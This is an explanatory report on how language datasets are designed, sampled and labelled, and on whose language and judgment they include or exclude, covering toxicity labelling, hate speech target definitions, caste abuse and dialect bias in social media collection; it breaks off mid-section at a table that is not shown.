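# Who is included and excluded when AI datasets are designed, collected and labelled

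## How a language dataset is made and who has a part in it

A language dataset is an organised collection of written or spoken language used to train or test AI systems. Some datasets are small and labelled, such as a few thousand film reviews, each marked to show whether the reviewer liked the film. Others are unlabelled and contain billions of web pages. Developers of modern language systems rely mainly on examples rather than handwritten linguistic rules. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. A system tends to do badly with language that is missing from its examples.

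The people who assemble a language dataset choose which website to draw on, which period to cover, which words to search for and which workers will do the labelling. Ciston (2025) notes in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* that another group with other tools would produce quite a different dataset, even if it set out to collect similar information. Each choice includes some people's language and judgment and excludes other people's, often unintentionally. For example, a researcher born in the United States who wants to detect offensive language will probably start from American English. The finished tool may then miss "presstitute", an insult that Indian speakers use for journalists.

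That example comes from *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which attributes it to positionality, the way a person's background, identity and experience shape what they notice and how they judge it. Everyone has a positionality, including careful researchers, and it enters a dataset through both the people who design the dataset and those who label it.

### The stages, followed through one dataset

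Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe in *Ex Machina* how a labelled dataset is made, from start to finish. They worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. They wanted to know how common personal attacks are on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and each other. A collection of posts from Twitter or Reddit goes through much the same stages.

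Making a language dataset begins with a task, which is the problem a system should solve, expressed as inputs and the outputs that should go with them. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of problems with datasets, defines "task" in nearly this way. In the Wikipedia case, the input is the text of one comment and the output is a judgement on whether it contains a personal attack.

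"Attack" is what social scientists call a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly, unlike the length of a comment. Hate, toxicity, text quality and socioeconomic status are also constructs. To measure a construct, a researcher needs an operationalisation, a concrete procedure that stands in for it, such as a keyword list, a sampling rule or a set of labelling instructions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) attributes many of the harms that computer systems cause to mismatches between constructs and their operationalisations. One of its cases is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers operationalise reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who breaks the law.

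Even people who have studied machine learning can confuse predicting an outcome with deciding it. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course to form teams and describe a prediction task. On the team that chose organ transplants, some members wrote that the system decides who should receive an organ, while others wrote that it predicts who would receive one.

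Annotators labelled the Wikipedia comments by answering the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?", with boxes to tick for several kinds of attack and one for none. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. This is a sensible way to get consistent answers, but it favours a wording that suits the annotators, and an editor targeted by the comments might have drawn the line elsewhere.

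The next step is to gather text. English Wikipedia held 63 million discussion comments from 2004 to 2015, far too many to label. In a random sample of 37,611, under 1% were attacks, which left very few examples to train on. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. About 17% of these were attacks. This provided more examples, but two-thirds of the final set came from people whom Wikipedia's moderators had already punished, so the moderators' idea of an attack had shaped the sample before any annotator saw it.

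An annotator is a person, or now often a language model, who labels data. The annotators here were workers on Crowdflower, a website that offers small paid jobs. Each had to pass a ten-question test, and anyone who scored below 70% lost access to the work. More test questions were mixed in with the real ones. Such a test catches people who click at random. It can also screen out workers who disagree sharply with the researchers about what counts as an attack, because the researchers chose the questions and the right answers. In this project the test excluded only about 2% of workers, so that effect cannot have been large.

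At least ten workers judged each comment, and they were not unanimous on most comments. On a standard scale of agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.45, which is typical for this kind of material. Someone then has to combine the ten answers into one, called the aggregated label, usually by majority vote. If seven of ten workers see an attack, the comment is recorded as an attack and the other three answers are left out. The dataset can instead record the share, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and the shares gave them a better classifier, even for predicting what the majority would think.

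A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each one a score. This one used only the words of a comment, with no information about who wrote it or to whom. It was about as accurate as the pooled answers of three crowdworkers. The researchers ran it over all 63 million comments, which extended the workers' judgments, in automated form, to millions of comments that none of them had read.

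The collaboration with Wikimedia grew into Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service that scores text for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the *New York Times* was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and that is likely to make people leave the discussion. The labelling instructions let annotators apply the label when only one of these conditions held, so the operationalisation was broader than the construct. Users of the service saw only the public definition.

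### Four roles

A community can have a part in a dataset, or lack one, in four ways. Its members may write the text, be its subject, label it, or live with the finished system, which may hide their posts or fail to protect them. When a hateful or abusive message is directed against a community, that community is the message's targeted group.

| Role | Who had it in the Wikipedia case | What a person in it can influence |
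|---|---|---|
| Author | Editors who wrote on English Wikipedia's discussion pages from 2004 to 2015 | The vocabulary and topics in the data |
| Person the text is about | Editors under attack, and any person or group that a comment mentions | Very little, since others do the describing |
| Annotator | Crowdflower workers who passed the test | Which comments count as attacks |
| Person affected | Anyone whose comments a later system scores, and anyone who reads what it lets through | Nothing, unless the makers ask |

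People who have one role in a dataset don't necessarily have another. An editor who was insulted appears in the Wikipedia data as the target, but a paid stranger decided whether the comment was an insult. Speakers of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, may write many of the posts in a sample while outsiders decide which of their phrases are rude.

The text used to train Jigsaw's early toxicity models contained plenty about gay people, but too much of it was abuse. Paullada and colleagues cite a finding that words for queer identities occurred disproportionately often in text labelled "toxic", so the models scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. More text of the same sort would have made the problem worse. The models needed ordinary sentences in which gay people and others use these words without hostility.

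People can also help label a dataset that doesn't include their own way of speaking. Indians make up a large part of the workforce on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site that researchers often use. An Indian worker there may label American comments, but these contain no Indian insults, so the worker's labels won't make the resulting classifier any better at finding them.

The people affected are nearly always the largest of the four groups. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the development population, from which the data comes, from the use population, on which the system runs, and warn that the two are not guaranteed to be similar. For example, Wikipedia's editors and a newspaper's readers are different groups with different norms. When a moderation system holds back a reader's comment, that reader has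 usually had no part in any earlier stage.

### Under-representation and misrepresentation

"Exclusion" covers two problems that need different solutions. A community is under-represented when a dataset contains too few examples of its language for a system to handle that language well. It is misrepresented when its language is included but interpreted by other people's standards.

Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary engineers to show that adding data corrects some biases but not others. One builds a smile detector that often misses women's smiles. She adds photographs of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a system that predicts which job candidates are suitable. It was trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it underrates women. He also adds many more rated women, but the system doesn't improve, because the raters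 had undervalued women and the new examples repeat that error.

A little algebra shows why. Take a single post, and let q be the share of annotators, drawn from the pool that labelled the data, who would call it toxic. Let c be the share of people in the writer's own community who would. A classifier trained on shares of votes produces a score, f, which estimates q. Its distance from the community's view then splits into two parts:

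f − c = (f − q) + (q − c)

More posts, labelled by the same pool, generally shrink f − q, the classifier's error in predicting its annotators. They do not change q − c, the difference between the annotators and the writer's community. If seven in ten annotators would call a joke toxic but only one in ten members of the writer's community would, a classifier that predicts its annotators perfectly differs from the community by 0.6, however large the dataset. Closing that gap takes different annotators, better instructions or more context for each post.

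The quantity c is an average over a community whose members disagree with one another. The algebra shows only that collecting more labels cannot settle how a text should be labelled, not that the writer's community is always the right judge. If the text contains a slur against a neighbouring group, for example, that group has a stronger claim to judge it.

A group can be under-represented even in an accurate sample. If a group writes 5% of all posts, an accurate sample gives it 5% of the examples, and Suresh and Guttag point out that this may still be too few for a reliable model. A designer who wants the system to work equally well for a small group may have to include more of its posts than a proportional sample would.

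Much of the work on fairness in AI has aimed at numerical parity between groups, which is easier to check than whose values guided the data collection. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) object in *Bringing the People Back In* that this approach leaves out those values. Paullada and colleagues similarly distinguish between the people a dataset includes and "whose gaze is represented" in it.

### Why old decisions persist

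Large language models start from another kind of dataset, the pretraining corpus, which is a very large body of text from which a model first learns by predicting missing or following words. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents in detail an open corpus of the same name, which contains three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About four-fifths of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This is too much text for annotators to read, so developers use programs to filter it. Those programs need labelled examples to learn from, and existing examples are the cheapest to use.

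For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained their filters for hateful and sexual content on Jigsaw's 2017 Toxic Comments dataset, which also consists of Wikipedia discussion comments. The filters scored sentences from across the web and removed those above a threshold, although the same paper acknowledges that toxicity has no single definition and that existing detection methods discriminate against minorities. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining data, describes a toxicity classifier trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples. Its developers judged it by how closely its scores matched those of the older tool, Perspective, on 50,000 web documents. Developers also reuse word lists. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed those whose addresses contained banned words, using lists from two earlier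 corpora.

Researchers reuse datasets largely for convenience. Labels cost money, and a widely used dataset lets researchers compare their results, which gives others a reason to use it too. Such a dataset becomes a benchmark, a common test for comparing systems. Denton and colleagues liken established datasets to infrastructure because once a dataset works smoothly, its users lose sight of the choices that went into it and treat it as neutral. For example, few people who download a toxicity filter ask who took the entry test to label its data.

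Reuse can also hide the errors it spreads. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues collected, 29 used it to filter pretraining data and 61 used it to grade the output of language models. If the same tool does both jobs and removes a community's harmless posts from the training text, the grading won't reveal the error, because the tool makes the same mistake there.

Withdrawing a dataset or a tool does not undo its influence. DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance footage from a university campus, went offline in June 2019, but Paullada and colleagues report that copies kept circulating and researchers kept publishing work that used them. Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026 and is offering users no direct help in moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was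 built from three of Jigsaw's public competitions and keeps Jigsaw's idea of toxicity in use.

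## Defining the task: which people and harms the definition covers

The Wikipedia researchers began with a fairly narrow question, whether a comment contains a personal attack. Most projects start from a vaguer aim, such as hiring good employees or keeping a website free of hate. Before a program can help, someone has to turn that aim into a target variable, the specific thing the program will predict. Often nobody has recorded the quality that matters, so developers use a proxy, something else they already have on record. For example, an employer who wants personable sales staff may predict each applicant's sales figures instead. Candidates who are good with customers but sell less then rank lower.

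### From a broad aim to a prediction

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how this happens inside a company. One of them spent six months in 2017 on the data science team of a large American e-commerce and media firm, and interviewed data scientists, managers and analysts. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who needed a car loan but had poor credit scores or short credit histories. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

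Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought of the person's salary, others of whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers follow different rules, so the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. However, few dealers told CarCorp whom they had accepted, which left too little data to train a program. The team turned to credit scores instead. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, but market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan. The task was now to predict whether a person's score was above 500.

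This last step excluded people. With matching, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. With the credit-score version, CarCorp would not have referred anyone it placed below 500, even if a dealer had lent to such people before. The team never explicitly debated the ethics of the change. It was influenced far more by the data it had, the price of buying more and the kind of task a program could handle.

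Matching was not obviously the fairer task. A program that learned from dealers' past decisions would have learned their prejudices too, while a simple threshold might have brought dealers customers they usually overlooked. The credit-score model did little better than a coin toss for people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project, so that version excluded no one in the end. The case shows how a team can narrow a task without noticing whom it leaves out, but not how often that happens.

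In American health care, using cost as a proxy for illness excluded many Black patients from extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial program that selects patients with complex needs for this help. The program uses the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and they look healthier in the records. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would raise the percentage of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

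### Hate speech: groups named, covered and found

Researchers have built hundreds of datasets for detecting hate speech, and many of them describe whom they meant to protect. That makes it possible to compare the intention with the result. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, searched three academic databases and found 341 papers, published up to March 2022, that introduced 492 datasets. They distinguish three kinds of target:

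- Conceptualised targets are the groups that researchers name in their definition of hate.
- Operationalised targets are the groups for which researchers take some concrete step, such as searching for relevant words or asking annotators to record who is under attack.
- Detected targets are the groups that turn up as targets in the finished data, whether or not anyone planned for them.

The harms a dataset's definition covers can differ from those its creators search for and those the finished dataset contains. A team might define hate as attacks based on race, gender or religion, then search only for sexist language, and end up with a dataset that also contains many attacks on political opponents.

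Yu and colleagues counted a group as included in a dataset if researchers named it or took steps to cover it. By that measure, 38% of the datasets included race, 35% gender, 32% religion, 22% sexuality and 19% political affiliation. Class, age, disability and body image were rare. Another 36% of the datasets named no group, because their makers studied abuse or toxicity in general. Such a dataset may still contain plenty of hate against disabled people, for instance, but its users can't know without checking.

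Researchers choose different groups in different languages. Race is the most common target in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish and French, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian. Since 61% of the datasets are in English, the field leans towards the groups that matter most to English-speaking researchers. A developer who translates English data to build a tool for another country also adopts its choice of groups. The balance has been improving since 2017 as researchers cover more languages and more kinds of target.

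These shares probably overstate the field's coverage. Yu and colleagues used broad categories, so a dataset about hatred of Muslims and one about hatred of Christians both count as "religion", and a dataset counted under "race" may not cover a particular racial group. But they included only papers written in English, so they may have missed work that researchers published in their own languages for local use.

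### How well plans match the data

Yu and colleagues compared the stages more closely in 15 widely used English datasets. Only three were built to cover exactly the groups that their makers had named. For another seven, the makers named groups but did not label them. The instructions often listed the groups, but annotators recorded only whether a message was hateful. Yes-or-no labels are cheaper, and many benchmarks require nothing more. Two teams covered more groups than they had named. One of these set out to collect hate against immigrants, found many arguments about politicians in its data and added politicians as a target. The last three datasets concerned general abuse, and their makers did not plan to cover any specific group.

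Yu and colleagues then searched the hateful messages in these datasets for words associated with 11 kinds of target. Where a dataset's makers had planned to cover particular groups, each category they had not planned for accounted for 1% to 16% of the hateful messages. These unplanned targets can change what a classifier learns. If attacks on women and on left-wing politics often occur together in the data, a tool advertised as detecting hatred of women may also suppress political opinions.

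The keyword search is crude, however. Yu and colleagues checked 33 of its matches by hand, three for each category, and found the right target in 21. They report this as an average precision of 68%, although 21 out of 33 is 64%. With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 78%. Some of the errors come from the word lists. The list for age includes "baby", "veterans" and "hitler", and the list for disability includes an insult aimed at liberals. The researchers did not measure how many targets the search missed.

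An unplanned category with a 1% or 2% share could therefore be mostly error, and even the 16% figure is only an estimate. The mismatch between definitions and procedures is better established, because three researchers read the papers independently and then resolved their disagreements. But they chose the 15 datasets for convenience, and datasets in other languages may differ.

The comparison also suggests that naming a group achieves little by itself. Groups that researchers named but took no steps to cover were often scarce or absent in the data, while those they named and took steps to cover appeared more often. Yu and colleagues suspect that having to label a group keeps everyone aware of it throughout the work. Teams with a strong interest in a group may also do both anyway.

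### What happens when a definition leaves out caste

Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy that affects hundreds of millions of people, mainly in South Asia. Dalits, whom higher castes once treated as "untouchable", are among those at the bottom. For *Online caste-hate speech* (Kain, Narayan and colleagues, 2021), the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, interviewed 12 scholars and activists from oppressed castes and tribes, most of them Dalits. The interviewees described a great deal of abuse, much of it hard for an outsider to recognise.

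One common insult is "quotawala", meaning a person who benefits from a quota. India's constitution provides for reserved places in education and public employment for disadvantaged castes, and the word implies that a Dalit student or employee did not deserve a place. Abusers also disguise insults, writing "Dull-it" for Dalit and calling members of the Pasmanda movement, which represents Dalit Muslims, "Pasanda", the name of a dish.

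Suppose that a team builds a dataset to detect hate based on race, religion, gender and disability, and doesn't think of caste. The omission affects each later stage:

1. **Sampling.** The team searches for posts with a list of slurs for the groups in its definition. "Quotawala" isn't on the list, so posts that contain it enter the dataset only by chance.
2. **Instructions.** One such post does get in. The instructions ask annotators whether it attacks someone because of race, religion, gender or disability. An annotator who knows nothing about caste sees a complaint about university admissions. An annotator from India may recognise the insult but finds no category for it. Both answer no.
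3. **Labels.** The post becomes an example of acceptable speech. A classifier that trains on it learns to let similar posts through.

The usual quality checks would not reveal the mistake. The annotators agree with each other, so the labels look reliable. The test data come from the same process, so a classifier that ignores caste abuse is scored as correct on these posts. Passi and Barocas note this danger for mislabelled data in general.

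Even the keyword search by Yu and colleagues would miss caste-based abuse. Their list of class keywords includes "chav" and "redneck", insults for poor or rural white people in Britain and the United States, but no caste terms.

Few definitions mention caste. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists the target groups for 18 English hate speech datasets, and only one dataset names caste. Two others include "descent", which the United Nations committee on racial discrimination takes to cover caste, though India's government disputes this. A few definitions end with a phrase such as "or similar". An annotator could read caste into either wording, but a crowdworker who labels posts for a few cents each is unlikely to know the committee's view.

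A platform that adds caste to its definition of hate speech also needs to give users a way to report caste-based hate. Facebook entered India in 2006 and added caste to its hate speech rules in 2018. Twitter followed in January 2020, but in August 2021 its form for reporting hateful posts still had no option for caste. In Yu and colleagues' terms, Twitter had conceptualised caste without operationalising it. Several of Kain and colleagues' interviewees said they found hate based on race or gender easier to report.

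A definition can also cover the right group but leave out some of the harm done to it. For example, a definition of caste-hate speech that counts only incitement to violence excludes mockery of "quota" students. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, a campaign group, uses a broader definition that includes communication that humiliates people or degrades their self-worth. A dataset that used this definition would need labelling instructions with examples of coded insults, and annotators who understood them.

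Kain and colleagues chose to interview outspoken people who use social media, so the interviews show what forms the abuse takes but not how common it is. The three steps above follow from how such datasets work, but the study did not test any classifiers, so it cannot show how much caste abuse a given system misses.

### Answers with no place for some people

Besides deciding what counts as hate, task designers decide which answers a system may give. Many language tasks that involve gender allow only two answers. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier survey of gender bias, which concluded that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language systems, had largely ignored non-binary genders.

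A program that guesses from a text whether its author is a man or a woman will be wrong about every non-binary author. If two in every hundred authors are non-binary, it can be right about 98 at most. It may still score 100% on its test, because the test data allow only the same two answers, and the people who made the data must have left non-binary authors out or recorded them as men or women. Collecting more data in the same way would not help. The designers would have to add another answer, let authors describe themselves, or ask whether the system needs to guess gender at all.

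Race categories cause similar problems. Field and colleagues examined 79 NLP papers on race and found that most treated it as a single fixed label, often taken from the United States census. The census counts Hispanic as an ethnicity, not a race, but surveys suggest that two-thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background. The right category also depends on the purpose. It often makes sense to record the race others perceive when studying discrimination, but researchers testing whether a system works well for people of different races need to know how those people identify themselves.

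*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets and found 24 in which annotators had to choose one label from several. If the labels are "sexist" and "casteist", an annotator has to pick one for abuse against a Dalit woman, even when it attacks both her gender and her caste.

### Making the choices deliberately

Khurana and colleagues set out five choices that every definition of hate speech involves, rather than proposing a single correct definition. They argue that each choice should depend on the purpose of the dataset. A social media company that wants its users to feel safe needs a broader definition than a police force looking for crimes.

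| Choice | What researchers decide | Who may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Which characteristics count, such as race, religion or caste | Members of any group not on the list |
| Dominance | Whether attacks on socially dominant groups count, fully or only when they call for violence | Members of dominant groups, under a strict rule |
| Speaker | Whether it matters who wrote the message | People who reclaim a slur for their own group, whose posts may look like abuse |
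| Reference to the group | What links the abuse to the group: a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur | Targets of coded insults that annotators don't recognise |
| Consequence | Which effects count: incitement to violence or hatred, or also discrimination and insult | People who face humiliation but no threats |

Khurana and colleagues would not count "They should lock you up!" as hate speech, even if its target belongs to a minority, because nothing in it refers to the group. They would count it if it ended with a slur for the group. Requiring a reference to the group separates hate from ordinary abuse, and most annotators could apply this rule. But it works less well for "Pasanda", because an annotator who doesn't know the code sees no reference to any group.

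Most researchers leave several of these choices open. Of the 20 English datasets that Khurana and colleagues compared, 18 specified target groups, but only four explicitly limited themselves to groups with less power, and none took the speaker into account. Leaving a choice open can be useful if it is intentional, for example when a researcher wants to learn which groups people regard as victims of hate and so lets annotators decide. If researchers leave it open by accident, each annotator has to make up their own rule, and the finished dataset doesn't record those rules.

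Wang and colleagues doubt that a complete definition of hate speech can exist. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model of something complicated, such as capitalism. An ideal type emphasizes the features a scholar considers important and plays down the rest. For example, a definition of hate that concentrates on slurs will miss antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often contain none.

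They conclude from this that researchers should take a reflexive approach, which means examining their own values and assumptions while they build a dataset and publishing these with it. Many researchers do not write their own definition. Of the 135 datasets, 17% had no definition and 53% used one from earlier work. A team that borrows a definition also takes over its list of groups, so if caste was missing from the original, it will be missing again.

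Reflexivity doesn't make every definition equally good, according to Wang and colleagues. They write that there could be as many ideal types as datasets, each valid in its own context, but that a definition has to suit its purpose. A definition that ignores caste plainly doesn't suit a tool for moderating Indian social media. A statement of values may still leave the data unchanged. It is reasonable to expect reflexive teams to produce better datasets, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Yu and colleagues suggest that researchers also involve the affected communities, who may notice omissions that a team would not find by examining itself.

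### When a narrow definition is right

A dataset doesn't have to cover everyone. A team that wants to detect sexism does nothing wrong by leaving out religion, as long as it says so. A narrow definition is easier for annotators to apply consistently, and stating it clearly lets users know what the dataset covers.

Khurana and colleagues give an example of a definition based on Dutch criminal law. It covers attacks based on race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, hetero- or homosexuality, and disability. Annotators check whether the text refers to one of these groups, and then whether it incites violence, hatred or discrimination. As in the law, an insult to a whole group also counts unless the group is a gender. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that the law takes a limited view of LGBTQ+ people and that the exception for gender is debatable. Even so, the definition suits a tool for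 detecting possible crimes, because if annotators added groups or insults that the law does not cover, the tool would flag legal speech as criminal.

The argument holds in practice only if researchers state their definition, build the dataset to match it and tell others what the dataset is for. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 papers on hate speech datasets in 20 languages. Two-thirds of the papers gave a clear definition, but only 16% compared it with national law, and three referred to the rules of the platform that had supplied the posts. Just one recommended how others should use the data. Rizwan and colleagues favoured influential papers, except in languages with few datasets, so obscure work alone does not explain these gaps. Similarly, in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, only three of 15 datasets matched their own definitions.

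Reuse weakens the argument further. When developers turn a dataset into a general filter, as they did with the Wikipedia labels, people may no longer see the definition behind it, even if the original paper stated it clearly.

Rizwan and colleagues want governments, platforms and researchers to align their definitions, while Wang and colleagues want each definition to fit its own purpose. The five choices offer some common ground because teams can use them to describe different definitions in the same terms. A platform could then see in advance that the Dutch definition leaves out insults to women as a group. If the platform used a classifier based on that definition as its only filter, those insults would stay online even if the documentation described the gap. A narrow definition is therefore easiest to defend where other rules or tools protect the people it leaves out.

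## Collecting posts from social media: who ends up in the sample

Twitter, now called X, was the source of 55% of the hate speech datasets that Yu and colleagues surveyed. A post can enter such a dataset only if its author uses the platform and posts publicly, and if the post is still online when researchers collect it. The platform's access tool must also return the post, the post must match a keyword or place, and a language detector must recognise its language.

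Small losses add up because they multiply. Suppose that a community writes N relevant public posts, that r₁ is the share that passes one filter, r₂ the share of the remainder that passes the next, and so on. The dataset then holds

n = N × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

posts from that community after four filters. A community that loses 5% of its posts each time keeps 81% of them, while one that loses 20% each time keeps only 41%.

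### Who uses the platform and who posts

Posts collected from a platform come only from people who use it. This doesn't always leave minorities under-represented. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) note in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that Black and Hispanic Americans were over-represented among Twitter's early users. Worldwide, however, Twitter's users came disproportionately from a few countries.

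Among a platform's users, those who post most have the most influence on a sample. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40 million people posted 375 million tweets on 21 September 2022, an average of about nine each. In a random sample of those tweets, a person who posted 50 times had 50 times as many chances to appear as a person who posted once. People who only read tweets could not appear, and neither could people with private accounts, some of whom may have locked them to escape abuse.

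In one widely used hate speech dataset of 16,914 tweets, a single user wrote 96% of the tweets labelled racist, and another wrote 44% of those labelled sexist. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) cite these figures as a warning in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. A classifier trained on such data may learn one person's habits instead of what racist posts have in common. Their own dataset starts from a random sample of tweets and contains at most 15 by any one user.

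### Whose posts the access tool returns

Researchers usually collect posts through an API, which lets a program request data from a platform. The platform's owner decides which posts the API returns. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured the effect by running test accounts on Instagram and TikTok around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts in the official research tools. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

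The missing Instagram posts came from people with small audiences. For much of the study period, Meta, which owns Instagram, gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the limit to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. These limits would exclude 11% and 2.5% of the same posts. The 50% figure therefore reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed.

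TikTok's tool leaves out everyone under 18. That removed only 0.6% of the posts in this test, but it would make the tool unsuitable for collecting a dataset about bullying among teenagers. Neither company's tool returns live streams or Stories, which normally disappear after a day, so people who post mainly in those formats are missing. The percentages come from accounts that sought out political posts, and another user's feed could give different results.

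### Keywords and places

Hateful tweets, like the attacks in the Wikipedia comments, are so rare that a random sample contains few of them. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had annotators label about 30,000 random tweets by Nigerian users and found 49 hateful ones, about one in 600. Most teams therefore search for tweets containing words they associate with hate.

Suppose two groups each receive 1,000 abusive posts. The word list catches 60% of the posts against the first group but 10% of those against the second, perhaps because the second group's abusers use coded insults such as "quotawala". The dataset then holds 600 posts against the first group and 100 against the second. A reader who counts them would wrongly infer that the first group receives six times as much abuse. A classifier built from the dataset would also be trained on far fewer examples of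 abuse against the second group.

A researcher who knew the catch rates could correct the counts, since 600 ÷ 0.6 and 100 ÷ 0.1 both give 1,000. But learning those rates requires a sample collected without keywords. The correction also can't recover the missing language, because the 900 posts that the keyword list missed use different words from the 100 it found.

In the Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues had compiled a list of 89 hate-related keywords and 45 names for groups that Nigerians often target. About 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample (46 of 49) contained none of these terms. With so few tweets, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%, but even at 83% the list would have missed most hateful tweets. The study did not compare how often the list caught hate against different groups, so the sixfold gap above remains an illustration.

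Keyword lists also change the kind of abuse in a dataset. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that the more a dataset relied on keywords, the less abuse it contained relative to merely offensive language. Swear words are easy to search for, but sarcasm and stereotypes often contain no suspicious word. Detectors then struggle with the abuse that the lists leave out. Rahman and colleagues tested three detectors, and the best scored 48% on hateful tweets with listed words and 27% on those without. The score combines how much of the hate a detector finds with how often the tweets it flags are hateful. Only 15 of the hateful test tweets had no listed word, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

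A keyword list made for one country can collect the wrong posts in another. A Hausa phrase that means "How are you" contains a word spelled like an American slur against Jews, and a classifier trained on American data rated Nigerian tweets with this greeting as very hateful. A keyword search for the slur would also collect these greetings.

One alternative is active learning. Researchers train a classifier on a small labelled set and run it over a large random collection. Annotators label the posts it rates most likely to be hateful, and the researchers retrain the classifier with these labels added. Tonneau and colleagues ran 25 rounds of 100 tweets each. In the resulting set, 72.5% of hateful tweets contained no listed keyword, compared with 7.5% in their keyword sample, and classifiers trained on the more varied set did better on random tweets. However, the process started from the keyword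 sample, so it could still have missed abuse unlike anything in that sample.

Selecting posts by location also excludes some users. Only 1–2% of tweets carry coordinates, so researchers often rely on the location that users type into their profiles. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) used a Google tool to match these entries to countries, which worked for about two-thirds of them. Some of the unmatched entries were jokes or vague phrases, but others were real places under another name, such as "Down Under". People who leave the field empty are also excluded unless they share their coordinates.

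### Language detectors and African American English

Researchers who want English posts usually run a language detector, a program that guesses which language a text is in, and discard the posts it doesn't label as English. These programs are trained mostly on standard written language. One popular detector, langid.py, classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. "Den" is a spelling of "then", and "finna" is an African American English word meaning "about to".

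To find out how often this happens, researchers first need to locate the dialect, and Twitter records neither dialect nor race. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, solved this with geography:

1. They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried coordinates in the United States, by 2.8 million users.
2. They matched each tweet to a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people and noted what percentage of residents were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets.
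3. They fitted a statistical model that treats every tweet as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each population. The neighbourhood provides a starting guess, and the words can overrule it. A person in a mostly Black area who writes standard English can therefore receive a low score for the African American vocabulary.
4. They kept users for whom the model attributed at least 80% of the language to one vocabulary. This gave them 830,000 tweets aligned with African American neighbourhoods and 7.3 million aligned with white ones.

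The method identifies language typical of certain neighbourhoods, not any individual's race. To check that it had found African American English, the researchers looked up 31 spellings that linguists associate with the dialect, such as "iont" for "I don't". Thirty were more typical of the African American vocabulary than of the others.

When Blodgett and colleagues ran langid.py on both collections, it classified 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. They read 300 of the tweets that langid.py or Twitter's detector had rejected and found only three that were clearly in another language.

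Part of the difference might have come from length, since the language of a short text is harder to identify. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length, 20,000 in all, using four detectors. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each detector recognised as English.

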